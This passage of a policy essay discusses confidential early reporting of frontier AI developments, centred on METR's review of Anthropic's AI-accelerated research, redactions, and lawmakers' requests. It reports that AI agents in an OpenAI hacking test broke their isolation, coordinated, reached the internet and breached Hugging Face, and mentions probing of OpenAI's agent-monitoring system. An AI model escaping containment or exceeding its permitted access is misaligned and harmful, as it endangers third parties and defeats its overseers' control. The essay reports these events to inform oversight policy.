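METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

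The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public learned of this disagreement on 5 November, sixteen weeks later.

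Anthropic had the right to redact this review too, but it left the comparison in. That suggests the admission that "two" was plausible revealed no important secret, and that the company could have published it in August.

### What rivals could learn from the evidence

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the material could accelerate other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same argument, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Three weeks before the study appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company would show to evaluators but not to the public.

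The argument that early disclosure could help rivals is plausible for some of the material. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the earlier examples, has found that most of its recent gains came from one change in how it trains models. If Birch, its rival, saw an estimate of the gain from each change, it would know where to put its own researchers, even without a description of the method. Details of a bottleneck could keep Birch from spending time on an approach that doesn't work.

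An earlier study by the same evaluator had much less of this difficulty. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions that METR pointed out, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Rivals can learn about a danger from evidence that an agent misbehaves, but they can use evidence about why progress is fast to copy that progress. Two studies are weak support for a rule, but they suggest that lawmakers could make safety findings public early and keep measurements of research speed confidential.

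The published conclusions also had some value to rivals, who learned that AI help probably explained most of Anthropic's speed-up and that METR had found nothing that would soon stop it. A company considering moving more of its computing to internal research would find that encouraging.

The published range was too wide to show whether Anthropic was holding back. If its true rate were 1.3 times the old one, a year's work would bring about 16 months of progress at the old speed, and if it were three times, three years. A competitor that would slow down only if Anthropic did couldn't tell from these figures whether to slow down. Better evidence might have narrowed the range, but much of that evidence was also the most useful for competitors to copy.

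It is hard to know how much of the redaction was necessary, because Anthropic benefits from keeping its lead and METR can't publish the removed material for others to judge. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

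### Requests from lawmakers

Anthropic has so far been less open with the UK Parliament than with METR. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the House of Commons, wrote on 27 November to ask for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK office, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, cited the material's commercial sensitivity and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

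Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, then asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case against publishing the material but said this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it private. He is right that publishing it and sharing it in confidence are separate, because White's explanation concerned other developers, not a committee. Anthropic might still doubt that MPs, whose ordinary work is public, could keep a secret as well as a specialist office could, but White's letter did not raise that objection.

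Members of the US Congress had a similar experience when they asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security lapses. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, says that both companies sent some information after he and dozens of colleagues wrote to them on 10 August, but that neither met the letter's standard. Such a letter can't compel an answer, and Mowshowitz argues that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows.

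Voluntary testing has the same weakness, since an official who depends on it may lose access to the model that matters most. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Ruberry's Semafor article of 9 September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. In December the Foreign Office told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", in an answer recorded in Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a company may agree to testing for one model and refuse it for the next.

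### How confidentiality can fail

A legal duty would remove the company's veto, but the government would then have to protect what it received. Governments usually start by limiting who can read it, as California does by restricting its summaries to staff who need them. This controls access to documents better than it controls what people remember. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons' science committee, objected that Matt Clifford was to take a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. In her letter to the minister, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asks what would prevent the sharing, "intentional or otherwise", of commercially valuable information. Nobody has shown that any information leaked. The same concern would apply to any official who reads Alder's filings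 and later works for Birch. Banning such moves for a year or two would help, but would also make it harder to hire people who understand the filings.

An exemption from public records law keeps a journalist or a competitor's lawyer from obtaining the files through a records request, but an employee could still leak them, and the exemption may not cover a copy held by another government.

Secure storage is harder to judge from outside. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, mentions two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR is a small evaluator, and a government office with filings from every leading company would be a far more valuable target.

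Officials could reduce that risk by reading the evidence on the company's premises and taking away only their conclusions, roughly as METR did. A stolen government database would then expose much less. But officials could not return to the raw data later if they had a new question or suspected that the company had misled them. Requiring the company to preserve everything officials had seen would partly solve this problem.

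Delayed publication can protect facts that go out of date. If the time horizons of AI models keep doubling about every 3.6 months, a horizon published a year late is about a tenth of the current one. A three-month delay protects much less, because the old figure is still more than half the current one. A training method may stay useful for longer than a year, so a single delay for every kind of content would be too long for some and too short for others.

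A short delay before publication suits security flaws because it gives the company time to fix them before potential attackers can read about them. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors AI agents inside OpenAI. On 22 October they published weaknesses they had found in the system as it stood on or before 21 July, which gave OpenAI three months to make repairs. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working systems, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this.

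Publishing only totals protects companies poorly when there are few of them. Suppose a government announces that three developers' training runs total 4.7 × 10^26 operations. Birch knows that its own run is 1.2 × 10^26, so Alder's can be at most 3.5 × 10^26. If Birch also knows from a leak that the third company's run is 1 × 10^26, it can work out that Alder's is exactly 2.5 × 10^26. Rounding the total would make this estimate less precise, but the public would learn very little from a figure vague enough to protect Alder, such as "several large runs".

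### When officials act on what they know

Even perfect secrecy over documents can't hide a visible decision. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Alder has a dangerous new model. Officials would send inspectors with a 60 per cent probability if Alder did have one, and with only a 2 per cent probability if it didn't. Birch then hears that inspectors have arrived. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

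(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 88 per cent.

Birch has learned the main finding without reading a page of the file.

Routine visits would hide some of this. If every company also had a 30 per cent chance of a random inspection each quarter, the same news would raise Birch's estimate only to about 36 per cent. Random inspections take staff time, but officials may also find something during them. This approach does not work for rare and drastic measures, because no government would order companies to stop work at random.

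In November the MP David Reed asked the Foreign Office about proposals to let the US government temporarily stop the development of advanced AI on safety grounds, and about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Officials can avoid signalling in words, as Elmore did by describing Britain's general monitoring and addressing neither the proposals nor the pause. But rivals had already learned from the pause that Anthropic had another model on the way.

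### Sharing New York's reports

Several governments may also want the same early report. The Lawfare article *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel to other states. New York's AI office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and state law already lets the office pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. The proposal therefore needs less political effort than passing a new law in every state.

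Narayan's argument is based on the risks of unreleased models. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an internal research model, with the usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Officials outside California and New York have as much reason as anyone to worry about such an attack, because the hacked company could be anywhere.

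The benefits depend on what information New York has available to share. Its summaries need not include test scores or training dates, so another state would learn about a risk but little about who was ahead. The lack of detail also makes a leak less damaging to the company. If New York later required fuller reports, the platform could become much more useful, but also more dangerous.

Each added recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each office had a 2 per cent chance of a leak in a year, and the chances were independent, ten offices would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak, and fifty offices 64 per cent. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but the growth in risk is a good reason to share the full summary with a few trained offices and send the rest an alert. New York would also need each recipient to confirm that its own records law protected the files. Sharing could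 also let states pool expertise, so that one engineer in Albany could explain a filing to officials in several capitals.

### Federal proposals

Sharing through the states doesn't help when no company has to file the information. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a federal framework that addresses a gap in the current rules. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, it would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The proposal is meant to give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in building AI while Jay Clayton's federal task force is shaping the government's relationship with developers.

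Other federal ideas start from a demand by Congress or from the danger itself. White's letter mentions an essay published that week by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that sets out five principles for AI safety legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

| Idea | Trigger | First recipient | How rivals could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
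| Americans for Responsible Innovation's framework | Using AI to develop new models | Federal government | Publication or a leak |
| Subpoena to Anthropic | A decision in Congress | Members of Congress and their staff | A hearing, a committee report or a leak |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Research that moves too fast | Whoever measures the speed | Open enforcement against a company |
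| Power to halt development | An official judgement that a system is unsafe | The officials who make the judgement | The halt itself |

The framework best fits the design of early confidential reporting, because officials could use it to learn about a model's first months of internal use and about models that a company never sells. Who receives the reports would matter a great deal, since a public report on how much of Alder's research AI was doing could spur rivals, as Charnock and colleagues fear. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies would also contest the details. A subpoena can reach existing evidence immediately, but it produces a single set of documents, not a regular series.

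### Burden, expertise and favoured companies

Companies object that reporting takes time. METR's study took roughly 27 weeks of one full-time person's work, or about 1,100 hours, not counting the time Anthropic's staff spent gathering data, sitting for interviews and reviewing the text for secrets. The Commerce Department's estimate for its 2024 rule works out to about 330 hours a year per company if fifteen companies had to report. Neither figure is a serious obstacle for a company with billions in revenue. The work would be harder for a small developer, but exempting firms below a revenue threshold deals with most of that problem.

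A more serious doubt is whether officials could understand what they received. METR's specialists had what they called unprecedented access, yet they disagreed among themselves and settled on a range from 1.3 to 3. A state employee with a short summary would do worse. Governments can buy some expertise, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute, but it is expensive. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A government could also appoint evaluators with METR's skills and require companies to admit them, which companies can now refuse to do.

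Early reporting may also favour established companies, because the firms that report will talk to officials often and may come to influence the rules that their smaller competitors must follow. Byrne raises a related concern that companies like Anthropic put competition with their peers ahead of public safety when they decide what to withhold. A government can limit this by publishing its criteria, the list of topics and the names of the companies that must report, while keeping their answers secret. In August 2026, the White House instead left its framework for testing new models unpublished.

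### What officials could do before release

A public report at release comes too late for several precautions. For example, if Alder's unreleased model can find flaws in widely used software, officials who learn this in September can warn the software's makers, who then have until March to fix the flaws. The officials could do this without naming Alder, although a sudden wave of repairs might make Birch curious.

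Officials could also inspect the safeguards on internal use. A transparency report at release can describe those safeguards only after months of exposure. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a report due at release could not have prevented it. Early notice might have helped if officials had known that OpenAI was about to test hacking agents with the safeguards off, and had the power to require stronger isolation. A quarterly summary would probably have arrived too late or left out the test.

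Officials who had both the private and public versions of a report could check whether the company was being candid. METR did this for Anthropic's August report, and a regulator could also require a correction. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban would be hard to use in that case because the law's list of dangers does not include a faster pace of research.

Officials could even help rivals hold back together. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, restraint depends on each company finding out soon enough if the other speeds up. A trusted office could watch both and announce only whether each was keeping to an agreed pace. That would tell Birch what it needs to know about Alder without revealing Alder's methods. The office would have to be accurate. If it had a 10 per cent chance each quarter of wrongly accusing a compliant company, there would be a 34 per cent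 chance of at least one false accusation in a year, and a single one could set off the race that the arrangement was meant to prevent.

Amodei's speed limit would need the same kind of measurement. If a law capped progress at one and a half times the old rate, an inspector could not tell from METR's published range of 1.3 to 3 whether Anthropic had broken it. The inspector would need the intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress, which Anthropic has so far refused to show to a parliamentary committee.
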